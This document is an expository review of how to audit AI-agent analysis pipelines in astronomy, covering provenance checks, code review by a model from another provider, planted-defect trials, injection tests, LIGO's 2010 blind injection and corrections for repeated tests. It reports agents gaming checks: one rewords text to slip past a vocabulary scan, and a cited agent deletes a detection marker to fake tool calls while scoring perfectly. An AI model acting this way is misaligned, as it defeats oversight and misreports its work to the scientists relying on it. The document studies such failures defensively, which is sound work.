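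The validator does not compare numbers with the text of cited papers, because software extracts text from PDF files unreliably. It checks that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, but not that the agent took it from the right place. For example, the pipeline measured polarization degrees of 3.37 percent for Cygnus X-1 in May 2022 and 3.73 percent in June. If one output listed both, an agent could swap them and the report would still pass.

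The rule also applies only to numbers, not to explanations. In a search for time lags between two measures of polarization, the agent that evaluates results cited a 1988 paper to explain why some correlation values exceeded 1, but that paper does not discuss such values. The search produced one lag, which the pipeline called a candidate rather than a detection after allowing for the 12 segments it had tested. The pipeline normally has two analysts from different providers, but in this search one computed everything and the other only replotted the results, so an auditor who saw both names in the log might have wrongly assumed that each had done its own analysis.

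### How a new tool enters the toolkit

A number can be traced to the tool that produced it and still be wrong, because the tool may be faulty. Zhou cites a benchmark by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy in which 215 of 222 tools written by an agent gave wrong results on every input the agent had not seen. Checks on the finished tasks can miss such tools, so Zhou's pipeline puts each new tool through seven automatic checks. In Zhou's trials of the tool-writing process, 68 of 386 submissions failed at least one check. The last column of the table shows how often submissions failed each check, and a submission can fail more than one.

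| Check | What it requires | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | A test runs the tool twice on real data and compares the outputs; each test passes or fails the same way twice | 1 |
| The tool's own tests | The changed tests pass, with at least one passing test | 10 |
| Banned vocabulary | The comments and text contain none of 35 phrases such as "fake data", "placeholder" or "for now" | 52 |
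| Data-fabricating code | No empty stand-in functions or added binary data; random-number generators and fixed lists of values go to the reviewer as findings | None listed |
| Parseability | Python can read the files | 1 |
| Structure | The tool has a description and a test file, and changes only permitted folders | 6 |
| Provenance | Figures exist, and the pipeline records the files and numbers that the tool produces | None listed |

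Most of these checks concern the form of the code. Only the tool's own tests can show that its results are wrong, and the coding agent writes those tests from another agent's instructions.

The vocabulary scan caused most of the failures, and its false rejections were the most frequent error among the checks themselves. It can also miss the practice it was meant to catch. In one case it rejected a test file for containing the word "synthetic", and the coding agent reworded the text without changing what the test did. The approved test still created two small tables of invented measurements, although the lead agent had earlier stated that "a test never generates data". This did little harm, since made-up cases with known answers are a normal way to test code.

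A language model from a different provider then reviews the code. It reads the instructions for the tool, the changes and the results of the automatic checks, and it can inspect the rest of the toolkit. It keeps no memory of earlier submissions, because other researchers found that claims of previous approval make reviewing agents more likely to approve vulnerable code. The coding agent normally has five attempts to satisfy both the automatic checks and the reviewer.

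One reason to choose another provider is that language models tend to favour their own output. Another is that models with similar training may share blind spots. Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, propose the same arrangement for research agents in general, but acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Later studies found that much of the apparent favouritism reflected real differences in quality, and that only about half of the significant cases remained when the judges did not know whose output they were reading. The idea that similar models share blind spots is still a conjecture. Dong and Chen tested their system by planting 43 defects in 30 pieces of work, but an audit found that the trial's blinding had failed. They conclude that two providers' models interpreted the same rules differently, and that the trial does not show which was better.

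Zhou's results also do not settle whether a reviewer is more lenient toward a coding agent from its own provider. In five trials where both came from the same provider, the reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, compared with between 1.6 and 2.8 when the coding agent came from another provider. A lenient reviewer would have rejected fewer, but five trials could easily miss a modest bias. Using a second provider is an easy precaution, but nobody has yet measured its benefit well.

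Dong and Chen also run scripts before any model reads the work, and no model may overrule a script's failure. A model can block the work only by citing a rule that a person wrote, and disputes that remain after a set number of rounds (three by default) go to a person. The scripts provide a safeguard that does not depend on which company trained the reviewer, which matters because models from rival companies probably learn from much the same public text and could make the same mistakes.

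In Zhou's pipeline, an approved tool goes to a working branch, a copy of the toolkit that the agents can use. A scientist then decides whether to promote it to the trusted branch, which the running pipeline cannot reach. Each tool enters as a single change, so the scientist can promote or remove it in one step. However, an analysis can use a tool as soon as it is on the working branch, so a number in a report may come from code that no person has read. Zhou has not measured how much work it takes a person to verify a tool.

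*MAASAI* describes a different approach, in which agents call established astronomy software whose performance others have already evaluated. This leaves less new code to check, but an agent can still choose the wrong program or give it the wrong input.

### Planting defects to test the checks

To measure how well the checks work, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit, one at a time, and submitted 69 changes without a planted defect.

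| Type of change | Submitted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by review | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned word | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, no banned word | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
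| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Designed to escape the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All planted defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Changes without a planted defect | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The automatic checks let 47 of the 65 defects through, and the reviewer stopped all but one of those. Four of the errors, including an angle with the wrong sign and a confusion of degrees with radians, appear twice in the evaluation. The automatic checks stopped these errors every time the tool came with a test that exposed them, and never when the test missed them. Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that code is correct until someone has checked which errors the tests would catch.

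The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect. Rejecting 58 percent of all changes at random would have stopped about 27 of the 47 planted defects. The reviewer stopped 46, and another language model that read its reasons found that it had named the planted defect in 44 of those rejections. Most of the objections behind the 40 "false" rejections also identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

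How much the review improves the toolkit depends on how often agents submit defective tools. If 200 of 1,000 submissions were defective, the automatic checks would let through 47/65 of them, about 145, along with all 800 sound submissions. About 15 percent of the accepted tools (145 of 945) would then be defective. Adding the review would reduce this to about 0.9 percent, because about 3 defective and 336 sound tools would pass. However, 464 sound submissions would go back for more work.

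Strict review can limit the science. In one repeat of the Cygnus X-1 analysis, the reviewer rejected all five versions of a tool because the code was not robust enough; for example, it could reuse outdated files. The run therefore measured only 8 of the 14 quantities and reported the others as missing. Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. They stopped 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three strictest models, all from the GPT family, caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes.

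The figure of 0.9 percent is probably optimistic. The reviewer let through one defect in 65, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. At that rate, nearly 5 percent of accepted tools would be defective. The calculation also assumes a single submission, whereas an agent normally has five, and the reviewer's verdicts vary. In two later runs, it rejected the defect it had let through. If agents resubmitted every rejected tool unchanged and each verdict were independent, five attempts would leave about 2 percent of accepted tools defective. In practice, the coding agent revises its work between attempts, which may fix the defect or may only satisfy the reviewer without fixing it.

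Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. Eleven of the 15 wrong results the tests missed came from objections the reviewer had raised during earlier analyses. Zhou used other GPT models as the reviewer then, but they came from the same provider and had already shown they could spot these errors. The reviewer still stopped 35 of the other 36 defects, so those eleven do not explain its success. A harder problem is that planted defects can only cover the kinds of error someone has thought of.

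The same person designed the pipeline, chose the defects and ran the test. The code is public, and Zhou offers the planted defects and verdicts on request, so another team could repeat the count. A trial would be more informative if outsiders planted defects from their own field without knowing how the checks work.

### A reproduction that agreed and was still off

Zhou asked the pipeline to reproduce the polarization of Cygnus X-1 reported in *Polarized x-rays constrain the disk-jet geometry in the black hole x-ray binary* (Krawczynski and colleagues, 2022). Zhou told the agents not to adjust their analysis towards the published values and to report any difference above three standard deviations (3 sigma). All 14 quantities were within that limit, but the ten that describe the polarization degree were all lower than the published values, six of them by more than 2 sigma. The angles agreed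 to within half a sigma.

The test of agreement was also looser than it looks. For the May 2022 observation, the pipeline measured a polarization degree of 3.37 ± 0.20 percent, and the published value is 4.01 ± 0.20 percent. The pipeline divided the difference, 0.64, by the combined uncertainty, √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28, and got about 2.3 sigma, which is within the 3-sigma limit. This formula is correct for two separate observations, whose chance errors are independent. Here both analyses used the same photons, so they share much of the chance error, which cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. The two values should therefore have been much closer than the formula allows, but the test counted a 16 percent difference as agreement.

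The pipeline reported that the offset was systematic but did not find the cause. According to Zhou, a separate pipeline traced it to event weighting, which gives more influence to photons whose polarization the detector measures well. Zhou and Krawczynski are both on the team behind that pipeline, so this explanation does not come from outsiders.

The provenance record could not reveal this because it contained no errors. The agents had used the correct observations, and the validator could trace every number to an approved tool. Weighting is also a normal choice. *The first X-ray polarimetric observation of the black hole binary LMC X-1* (2023) describes an analysis that used the same kind, so an auditor who saw the setting in the log would have had no reason to object. The record shows which option an agent chose, but not how the answer would have changed with another.

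Repeating the analysis did not help either. Zhou ran the same request six more times, three of them with weaker models in the main roles, and every run gave low polarization degrees. Isolating the cause requires running the analysis twice on the same photons, with and without weights, and changing nothing else. The provenance record makes this easier because it contains the exact starting settings, but someone has to suspect the weighting first.

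Software versions can cause similar problems. *Probing the accretion geometry of black hole X-ray binaries* (2025) reports no detectable polarization in an observation where an earlier team had found about 1.3 percent. It suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier team's version of the IXPE software had bugs that a newer version fixed. Even if a log of the earlier analysis had recorded the version correctly, nobody reading it at the time would have known that it mattered.

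### Errors in the science and in trusted code

Another of Zhou's analyses shows how a valid calculation can support a misleading conclusion. The pipeline compared polarization with hardness, a measure of how much of a source's X-ray light has high energy. The hardness ratio is (H − S)/(H + S), where H and S are the count rates at high and low energies. Across 24 detections from four sources, polarization and hardness had a rank correlation of 0.947, where 1 would mean that they always rose together.

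Gas between a source and the telescope absorbs low-energy X-rays more than high-energy ones. Suppose a source would give 100 low-energy and 50 high-energy counts per second without absorption, a hardness ratio of −0.33. If gas removes 60 of the low-energy counts, the ratio becomes +0.11, even though the source has not changed. Heavy absorption affects one of the four sources, 4U 1630–47. The pipeline neither detected nor corrected for this, so 4U 1630–47 appeared harder than Cygnus X-1 in its hard state, and the two points from 4U 1630–47 helped create the overall trend.

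The trend within a single source is more trustworthy, because comparing a source with itself avoids differences in absorption between sources. It holds for Cygnus X-1 and Swift J1727.8–1613 but is not significant for LMC X-3. In the separate pipeline, which analysed the same 29 observations, a reviewing agent did suspect that mixing sources had created the combined correlation. No tool had malfunctioned and every plotted value was traceable, so catching the error required knowing how gas absorbs X-rays.

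Human-written code can also be defective. One human-written program in Zhou's toolkit had an indexing error that dropped one of IXPE's three detector units. It also added uncertainties where it should have added variances, which are the squares of the uncertainties. For two equal uncertainties of 0.2, the correct total is 0.28, but adding them directly gives 0.4. Losing a detector and overstating the errors both make a result look less precise but still plausible, so such a bug is easy to miss. The automatic checks apply only to new tools, and the validator accepts numbers from human-written tools without checking them further. A person eventually reported the bug, and the coding agent fixed it and added a test to keep it from returning.

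### Checking the figure instead of the code

A scientist can sometimes see from a plot that a result is wrong, without reading any code. Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, built a similar check into a system of agents for cosmology. Whenever an agent produces a plot, a language model lists the features the plot should have. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then compares the plot with the list without seeing the code. If it finds a problem, another agent reads the code and proposes a fix.

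In one example, the agents plotted the temperature variations of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. The horizontal axis is the multipole, ℓ, which is larger for smaller patches of sky. The predicted first peak is near ℓ = 220, with a height of about 5,600 square microkelvins. The plot's first peak was near 900, and the curve was far too high. Astronomers conventionally multiply the raw values by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π. The software had already done this, and the agent's script did it again. The factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and grows with ℓ, so the second multiplication raised the curve and shifted the peak to higher ℓ. After the fix, the plot matched the prediction.

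A rule that only requires tracing numbers to their source would probably have missed this mistake. The script ran without errors and would have given the same values each time. A good test against a known spectrum would have caught it, but someone would have had to think to write one.

Gandhi and colleagues also gave their system ten tasks that required finding an unexpected feature in a dataset. With a model that judged the plots, the system solved 7 or 8 of the ten. The same workflow solved 5 when it used printed statistics instead, and agents that only wrote code solved 2 or 3. The text-only systems tended to miss double peaks and patterns in the residuals of a fit because the averages looked fine. These results are encouraging, but the gain from images was only two or three tasks, and the researchers made the datasets. The tasks also measured whether the system discovered a feature, not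 how often it caught a faulty analysis.

Judging results by their figures works best when someone already knows what the figures should look like. For a new kind of object, a list of expected features might cause the system to "correct" a real discovery until it matches the theory. Gandhi and colleagues therefore have a separate mode that tests alternative models when an unexpected feature appears. The list can also be incomplete. In Zhou's survey, the evaluating agent could read figures, and the pipeline's plot coloured each point by source, but the pipeline still missed the absorption problem.

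A simple plot would have been enough to reveal the Cygnus X-1 offset. If an auditor plots each difference from the published value around a line at zero, all ten polarization degrees fall on the same side. In a table headed "within 3 sigma", each looks acceptable by itself.

### What a human auditor should sample first

An auditor with one afternoon cannot read every line of code, so the order of the checks matters. The teams did not compare different orders in a trial, so the order below is based on the failures described above.

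An audit starts with the main conclusion and the agent's own review of its work. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, agents often wrote down the flaw that undermined their conclusion, so searching the log for unresolved objections may take only a few minutes. Interpretations deserve more suspicion than individual measurements because many interpretations in the Kosmos reports failed.

Next, the auditor should open the raw data behind the most important number and count its contents. An empty file cannot be the source of 2,400 reported measurements, and data from a satellite with three detector units should include all three. These counts would have exposed both the invented sensor readings and the human-written bug, and the auditor can make them without understanding the agent's code.

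The auditor next examines the newest code that affects the main result, starting with its tests. The auditor can introduce an error on purpose, such as reversing the sign of an angle, and run the tests again. If they still pass, they don't show that the original sign was correct. Shared code is also worth checking, even if people wrote it long ago, because a mistake there affects every result that depends on it.

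The next useful check is to repeat the analysis with one reasonable choice changed, such as the event weights, the background subtraction or the correction for absorption. A conclusion that holds up may still be wrong, but if the result changes a lot, the paper has to justify that choice.

Any remaining time should go to checking a random sample of the other statements. The targeted checks cover the places where errors are likely, so they do not measure how common errors are in the report as a whole. If one statement in five is wrong, a random sample of ten has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one error. Even if all ten are correct, about a quarter of the report could still be wrong. A sample of thirty with no errors would put the error rate below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

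## Testing a search with known signals and counting its attempts

A search can run on correct code and still miss most of the planets in its data, or mistake a lot of noise for planets. Astronomers can't detect either problem from the results alone, because they don't know how many planets are really there. They therefore run the same search on data where they do know the answer, which they make by adding artificial signals to real data or by rearranging the data so that real signals no longer look like signals.

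### Adding signals to see what a search misses

In injection and recovery, a team adds artificial signals to real data, runs the whole search, and counts how many it recovers. Completeness is the number recovered divided by the number injected. If a team injects 1,000 transits, the search finds 800 of them and vetting passes 680 of those, completeness is 80 percent for the search, 85 percent for vetting and 68 percent overall.

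*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test for the Kepler telescope's final planet catalogue. The team added a model transit signal to the pixels of each of 146,294 stars and processed the altered pixels like the originals. A fixed program called the Robovetter then vetted every signal the search found, real or artificial. According to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), this full automation allowed the first attempt to quantify both what the catalogue misses and what it wrongly includes.

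The Robovetter passed more than 85 percent of the detected injections with periods under 100 days. It passed 76.7 percent of weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars. Both figures describe vetting alone, so the share of all such planets that reach the catalogue is lower.

The average recovery rate for injected signals can mislead when their mix of periods differs from that of real signals. The Kepler team injected mostly long-period signals, because those are the hardest to find, but most real candidates have short periods. Suppose a search recovers 95 percent of short-period planets and 75 percent of long-period ones. If nine in ten injections have long periods, the average recovery rate is 77 percent, but if nine in ten real planets have short periods, the search finds 93 percent of all real planets.

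Injecting known signals tests only the steps that come after the injection. The Kepler team added its signals to calibrated pixels, so the test would have missed a calibration fault. The model transits also left out the pulsations and churning of a real star's surface. An agent could therefore recover a high fraction of simplified artificial transits but a lower fraction of real ones.

The test must also use the same software as the search. Kepler's list of detections included 1,498 signals caused only by a bug in the search program. Other researchers tested the search by injecting transits into light curves, but the bug was absent from those tests. Their measurements therefore did not apply to the 1,498 signals, and Thompson and colleagues left those signals out of the catalogue. This problem is harder to avoid with an agent. The *Infinity Machine* referee was rewritten four times during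 the work, and a completeness measured for one version does not apply to the next.

### Searching data with nothing in them

To measure how much noise the search accepts as planets, which injection cannot show, Thompson and colleagues altered the light curves in two ways that keep much of the noise but leave no planets for the search to find. They turned the curves upside down, so that each real dip became a bump, which the search ignores. Noise that swings both ways still produced false dips. They also reordered the data, putting the fourth year first, then the third, the second and the first, so that transits no longer recurred at regular intervals but seasonal artefacts stayed in their season.

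Inverting the data and scrambling it each fail to reproduce some kinds of noise. A cosmic ray can suddenly make a pixel less sensitive, and inversion turns the resulting drop in brightness into a rise. Scrambling disrupts a kind of electronic noise that returned about every 372 days, when the spacecraft's rotation brought a star back onto the same detector. Together, the inverted and scrambled sets resembled the real false alarms fairly well, although the share that failed a given test differed by as much as 40 percent at some periods. The team removed stars with known eclipsing binaries or possible planets from both sets, because the Robovetter easily rejects an upside-down transit and including those stars would have made it look better than it is.

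The simulated false alarms provide E, the share of them that vetting rejects. Thompson and colleagues use it to estimate reliability, R, the share of candidates that are not false alarms:

R = 1 − (rejected / passed) × (1 − E) / E

Here "rejected" and "passed" are counts of signals in the real data. Suppose vetting rejects 1,000 signals and passes 100, and E is 0.99. If the 1,000 rejected signals are 99 percent of all the false alarms, there were about 1,010 false alarms in total, so about 10 of the 100 signals that passed are false alarms. This gives R = 1 − (1,000/100) × (0.01/0.99), or about 0.90.

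Vetting that lets through only 1 percent of the noise can therefore produce a catalogue that is one-tenth noise, if there are ten false alarms for every candidate. The estimated reliability is also very sensitive to E. It drops to 0.80 when E is 0.98, and to an impossible −0.11 when E is 0.90. Thompson and colleagues explain that a negative value can arise when the measured E is lower than the true one, so simulated noise that is harder to reject than the real noise can make the estimate invalid.

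Reliability was above 98 percent for Kepler candidates with periods under 100 days, but only 50.5 percent for weak signals with periods between 200 and 500 days, so about half of the candidates in the second group are probably noise. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) shows a large excess of weak detections near 372 days, the period of the electronic noise. People looking for another Earth are most interested in orbits of about this length. Thompson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of how common small planets are in such orbits, which changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a few candidates were reliable.

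The formula covers noise only. A catalogue can be 98 percent reliable in this sense and still contain many eclipsing binaries.

The Kepler team also used the artificial data to help choose the Robovetter's thresholds. An optimiser found settings that kept about 80 percent of the injections and rejected 99.56 percent of the false alarms, and the team then adjusted the settings by hand, using confirmed planets and known false positives. A program tends to score too well on data that guided its design. The effect is probably small for a program with a limited set of thresholds and tens of thousands of test signals. An agent that can rewrite its method after each test has far more freedom to fit the test data, so it needs a final test on data it has never seen. The Kepler team made two more scrambled versions after finishing its analysis, and new sets like these would suit such a test.

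### Known objects and later data

Recovering known objects, the test used in the *Infinity Machine* search, takes less work than injecting signals. But known objects tend to be the easy ones to detect, since earlier searches already found them. Unlike an injected signal, a known planet also has a published period that a language model may have read, in which case the test partly measures the model's memory.

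In the same search, the final referee rejected all 80 random fakes, but its true acceptance rate for such fakes could still be as high as 3.7 percent. At that rate, a search that produced 5,000 noise signals would end up with 185 false candidates.

Held-out data, which the search has not used, can test a single candidate, as later TESS data did for the surviving *Infinity Machine* signal. A correct prediction is evidence that the signal is not due to chance, but an eclipsing binary could still have produced it. The test also becomes weaker as more candidates are tried. An agent that checks ten candidates against the later data and reports only the one that passes has had ten chances to find a match by luck.

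TESS data are public, so an agent with internet access could read the later data before making its prediction. Nobody can rule this out unless the agent's log lists the files that its scripts read.

### The fake signal of September 2010

Physicists have tested the entire process from detector to discovery paper with a signal that the analysts did not know was artificial. In 2010, nobody had yet directly detected a gravitational wave, a tiny distortion of space produced, for instance, when two black holes merge. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors at Hanford and Livingston in the United States, and Virgo is a similar detector in Italy.

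LIGO can imitate a gravitational wave by physically moving the detector's mirrors, as Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) describe in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*. The detector responds much as it would to a real wave, so this tests the hardware as well as the analysis. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports thousands of such injections at scheduled and catalogued times. For a blind injection, a small team adds a signal and keeps its timing secret. In an earlier run, described in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the team also kept secret the number of blind injections, which could be zero.

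On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. The analysts knew it might be a blind injection but proceeded as if it were real. They alerted robotic telescopes and an X-ray satellite, which photographed the sky over the following days, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*. The telescopes found no new object, according to 2011 seminar slides from ICRR, a Japanese cosmic-ray research institute.

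*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that the team examined data from seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors and found nothing that could explain the signal. A loud burst of noise had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the signal, so the team removed the burst and repeated the analysis. The results indicated that the burst and the signal were unrelated.

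To estimate how often noise alone would produce such a match, the team shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both sites almost together, so any match found after a shift longer than the wave's travel time between them is an accident. From the first 100 shifts, the team could conclude only that noise would produce a match like this less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of data. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the signal, a rate of one per 40,000 years.

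The search sorted its events into three mass ranges and two detector combinations, so noise could produce a match in any of six categories. To account for all six, the team reported a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years, and a false-alarm probability of about 7 in 100,000 for the amount of data it analysed.

The false alarm rate depended on whether to exclude the seconds around the signal, a choice the team had to confront after seeing the candidate. All five accidental matches paired the signal at Hanford with shifted noise from Livingston, so excluding those seconds left no matches. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, mentions an extrapolation in which excluding them makes the rate about a hundred times lower, but stresses that this is not established.

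The collaborations wrote a paper and voted to submit it if the signal proved real. At a joint meeting in March 2011, managers opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was an injection. LIGO describes the exercise as an end-to-end test, and it covered everything from the mirrors to the vote. In its slides, LIGO (2017) describes the collaboration's first agreement on what evidence it would need to claim a detection as a success.

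One recovered signal is weak evidence of completeness, since one success in one attempt is compatible with a true value as low as 5 percent. ICRR's slides also show that a second search, which looked for bursts of any shape, did not count the event as a detection. The estimated rate at which noise would produce an equally strong event was once every 3.27 years, above the search's limit of once every eight years. The exercise also did not measure how often the collaboration would mistake convincing noise for a real signal.

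The injected signal was also faulty because the injection team had used old software, which reversed the sign of one detector's data and used a less exact model of the wave. These faults explained some of the puzzles that had bothered the analysts.

### What a blind test of an agent would need

The LIGO analysts did not try to open the envelope early, but an agent may tamper with a test it can access. Zhou cites an experiment in which a script detected a self-modifying coding agent's faked tool calls by counting copies of a marker. The agent removed the code that produced the marker and received a perfect score while still faking tool calls. Zhou's pipeline keeps its checking code in a folder that the operating system prevents the agents from reaching. In a blind test, the list of injected signals needs at least the same protection.

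An agent can sometimes work out which signals were injected even when the key is hidden. Telescope data are often public, so the agent could download the original file, subtract it from the altered one and see every injection. It might do this innocently, to check that its data were intact. The testers therefore have to block access to the archive or use unreleased data.

File labels can also reveal which signals are artificial. LIGO's public files include a second-by-second flag for known injections. Zhou's pipeline gives artificial data an identifier that marks it as synthetic, which helps keep invented numbers out of a report but would unblind a test. The person who holds the key should store that label separately and restore it after the test. The 2010 signal can no longer serve as a blind test because the *blind_injection* page on GWOSC, the public archive of gravitational-wave data,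 gives its exact time and says that it was simulated.

Some other requirements follow from the tests on Kepler and LIGO data:

- The human operator must not know the key either, because a hint in a prompt is enough to reveal it.
- Some datasets should contain no injections, and others should contain decoys such as artificial eclipsing binaries. Otherwise an agent could score well by reporting everything.
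- The testers fix the model version, prompt, tools and thresholds beforehand, and the agent submits its final list before anyone opens the key.
- Somebody who did not write the injection software checks a few of the artificial signals.

The number of injections affects how precisely completeness can be estimated. If an agent recovers 18 of 20 signals, its estimated completeness is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of about 68 to 99 percent. Because agents vary between runs, spreading the injections over several runs is better than putting them all in one.

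### Correcting for repeated tests

These tests measure a search whose method is fixed. When someone claims a particular signal, the number of attempts behind it matters too. Let p be the probability that noise alone passes one test. Noise fails that test with probability 1 − p, and fails N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that noise passes at least one of them is therefore

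p_global = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To search for a time lag in Zhou's X-ray data, the pipeline recorded the strongest correlation between two measures of polarization at any lag in each segment of data. It then shuffled the time order of one measure 1,000 times and recorded the strongest correlation each time. For one observation of the source Cygnus X-3, p was 0.0060, below the request's threshold of 0.01. But the pipeline had tested 12 segments, and the chance of at least one p-value that low in 12 tests is about 0.07 (1 − 0.994^12) if there is no real lag, so it reported the lag only as a candidate.

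Even 0.07 may be too low, because shuffling individual points destroys any slow drift in the data, and two drifting series can correlate strongly by chance. The Kepler team preserved such patterns in its noise by moving whole years of data at a time.

In another analysis, the pipeline tested whether polarization stayed constant during each of six observations. Five gave p-values between 0.75 and 0.98, and the sixth gave 0.0079. Correcting for six tests raises the lowest value to 0.046, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and Zhou calls the variability marginal. The pipeline also calculated separate p-values for individual quantities such as the polarization degree and angle, but its instructions for the tool had named one combined test as authoritative. If the pipeline could have chosen between two independent tests for each observation, the correction would have had to cover 12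 tests, giving 0.09.

Which tests to count in N is partly a matter of judgement. In the time-lag analysis, the pipeline also ran four tests for trends across the segments. Including them raises N to 16 and the probability for Cygnus X-3 from 0.07 to 0.09. One of the four gave p = 0.0030, which is still below 0.05 after correction for 16 tests. The pipeline's report did not include this trend as a finding, because it depended on three segments with weak polarization, whose lags were longer than a single visit to the source. The formula corrects for chance but not for a flaw in the method that affects every attempt.

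### When nobody knows the number of attempts

An agent can easily try five filters, four thresholds and three period ranges on the same light curve, which makes 60 combinations. If noise has a 1 percent chance of passing each one and the attempts are independent, it has a 45 percent chance of passing at least one. A paper that describes only the successful combination would report 1 percent. The final code doesn't show the other 59 attempts, so the total is unknown unless the agent's software logged every attempt, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned.

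A complete log gives the number of attempts, but the attempts are not independent. Two similar filters respond to much the same noise, so the second adds little to the chance of a false alarm. That chance would be 14 percent if the 60 combinations behaved like 15 independent ones, and would stay at 1 percent if they were all effectively the same test. It cannot exceed N × p, here 60 percent, however the attempts are related, so the logged count gives an upper limit even when the formula is only approximate.

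Rerunning all 60 combinations on many scrambled copies of the data gives a better answer. The global probability is the share of copies whose best result is at least as strong as the best real one, and it accounts for overlap among the attempts. Zhou's pipeline did this for the lags within each segment by comparing the strongest real correlation with the strongest shuffled one.

Counting a search's attempts is straightforward when the list of combinations is fixed. But an agent may choose its next filter after seeing the last result, and stop when it finds something. It would have made other choices with other data, so the log of one run does not list everything it might have tried. For a fair test, the agent has to repeat its search from the start on scrambled data.

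Repeating an agent's whole analysis many times can be expensive. Zhou's time-lag analysis cost $377 and took 12 hours. A hundred repeats would cost about $38,000 and could not measure a probability much below 1 percent. Writing code accounted for 78 percent of the cost, so repeating only the analysis with the finished tools would be much cheaper, but it would not test the choices the agent made while writing them. In Zhou's analysis, later sessions changed the tools after an agent had already run them once, and one change affected how the software divided a long observation.

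An agent can search very widely with little harm if it counts and reports its attempts and raises the detection threshold to match. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at one in a thousand, a single test needs a signal about 3.1 standard deviations above the noise, and each of a million independent tests needs about 6.0. The 2012 review of gravitational-wave searches notes that the required signal strength grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns tried, and that many searches use more than ten trillion patterns.

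### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it controls | What it leaves open | Extra condition for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Which tests count, and how many | A bad rule stays in force | Fix the prompt, model version and tools too |
| Blinded data | Steering towards an expected answer | The number of attempts | The agent cannot fetch the original data |
| Held-out data | Luck from any number of earlier attempts | Errors that repeat in the new data | No access until the prediction is on file |
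| Complete search log | Unreported attempts | Choices the agent would have made with other data | Software records every attempt automatically |

Zhou's time-lag request contained part of a plan. Zhou set the thresholds, said that finding nothing was a publishable result, and told the agents not to "back-fill a detection". This probably helped, but the agents could still change the tools. A fuller plan would also have frozen the tools after a trial on artificial data.

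Plans can also be wrong. An earlier blind injection coincided with high seismic noise at Livingston, and the team's existing rule for such periods rejected it. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) states that the team would probably have pursued the signal anyway if it had not been an injection, and would have ruled out the seismic activity as its cause. That might have been the right decision, but a team that overrides its rules only for attractive candidates can no longer trust its false alarm rate. Abadie and colleagues allowed for such cases with a second search for loud signals that applied fewer of the exclusion rules. An agent's plan could likewise name the permitted exceptions and require a person to decide on any others.

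Blinding works best when there is a known answer to guard against. Zhou's agents had the published polarization of Cygnus X-1 when they reanalysed the data. Withholding the values would have been safer, but a model may remember them from its training. A colleague could instead rotate the measured direction of every photon by the same secret angle and reveal that angle only after the analysis was final. Remembering the published polarization angle would then not help the model. The rotation would not hide the polarization degree, because it leaves the degree unchanged.

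Held-out data are the strongest of these remedies against an unknown N, because a test of a prediction made in advance is valid however many attempts preceded it. However, holding data out makes a search less sensitive. A planet with a one-year orbit crosses its star only about four times in four years of Kepler data, so setting aside half the data would leave about two crossings, too few for a search that needs three. Abadie and colleagues set aside about a tenth of their data for tuning and left it out of their final rate limits. When a signal is too rare for the data to be split, or happens only once, the best substitute is a fixed plan and a complete log, with reruns on scrambled data to measure how often the same agent would have found something in noise.

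## What makes a second check independent

A planet search can recover injected planets, reject scrambled data, and still report an eclipsing binary as a planet. Its candidates therefore need a second check, which adds little if it would fail for the same reason as the first. This can happen when the two checks share code, data, an instrument, or the assumptions of the people and agents who ran them, or when the same physical effect affects both.

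### From the same code to a different physical effect

The table lists five checks of a transiting planet, from the one that shares the most with the original work to the one that shares the least. Each check also changes everything that the checks above it change.

| Check | An error it would expose | An error it would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same data | A reported period that the code never produced | A coding error that doubles the period |
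| New code, same data | That coding error | A dip caused by a disturbance of the spacecraft |
| New data, same instrument | A disturbance that happened once | An eclipsing binary in the same pixel as the target |
| Another instrument | That binary, if the new images are sharper | A small star the size of a large planet |
| Another physical effect, such as the host star's velocity | The small star, from its mass | A wrong mass for the host star, on which the companion's mass depends |

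A check can be less independent than its name suggests. If images from a second telescope go through the first team's program, the check repeats any coding errors in that program, including ones that simply rewriting the program would have caught.

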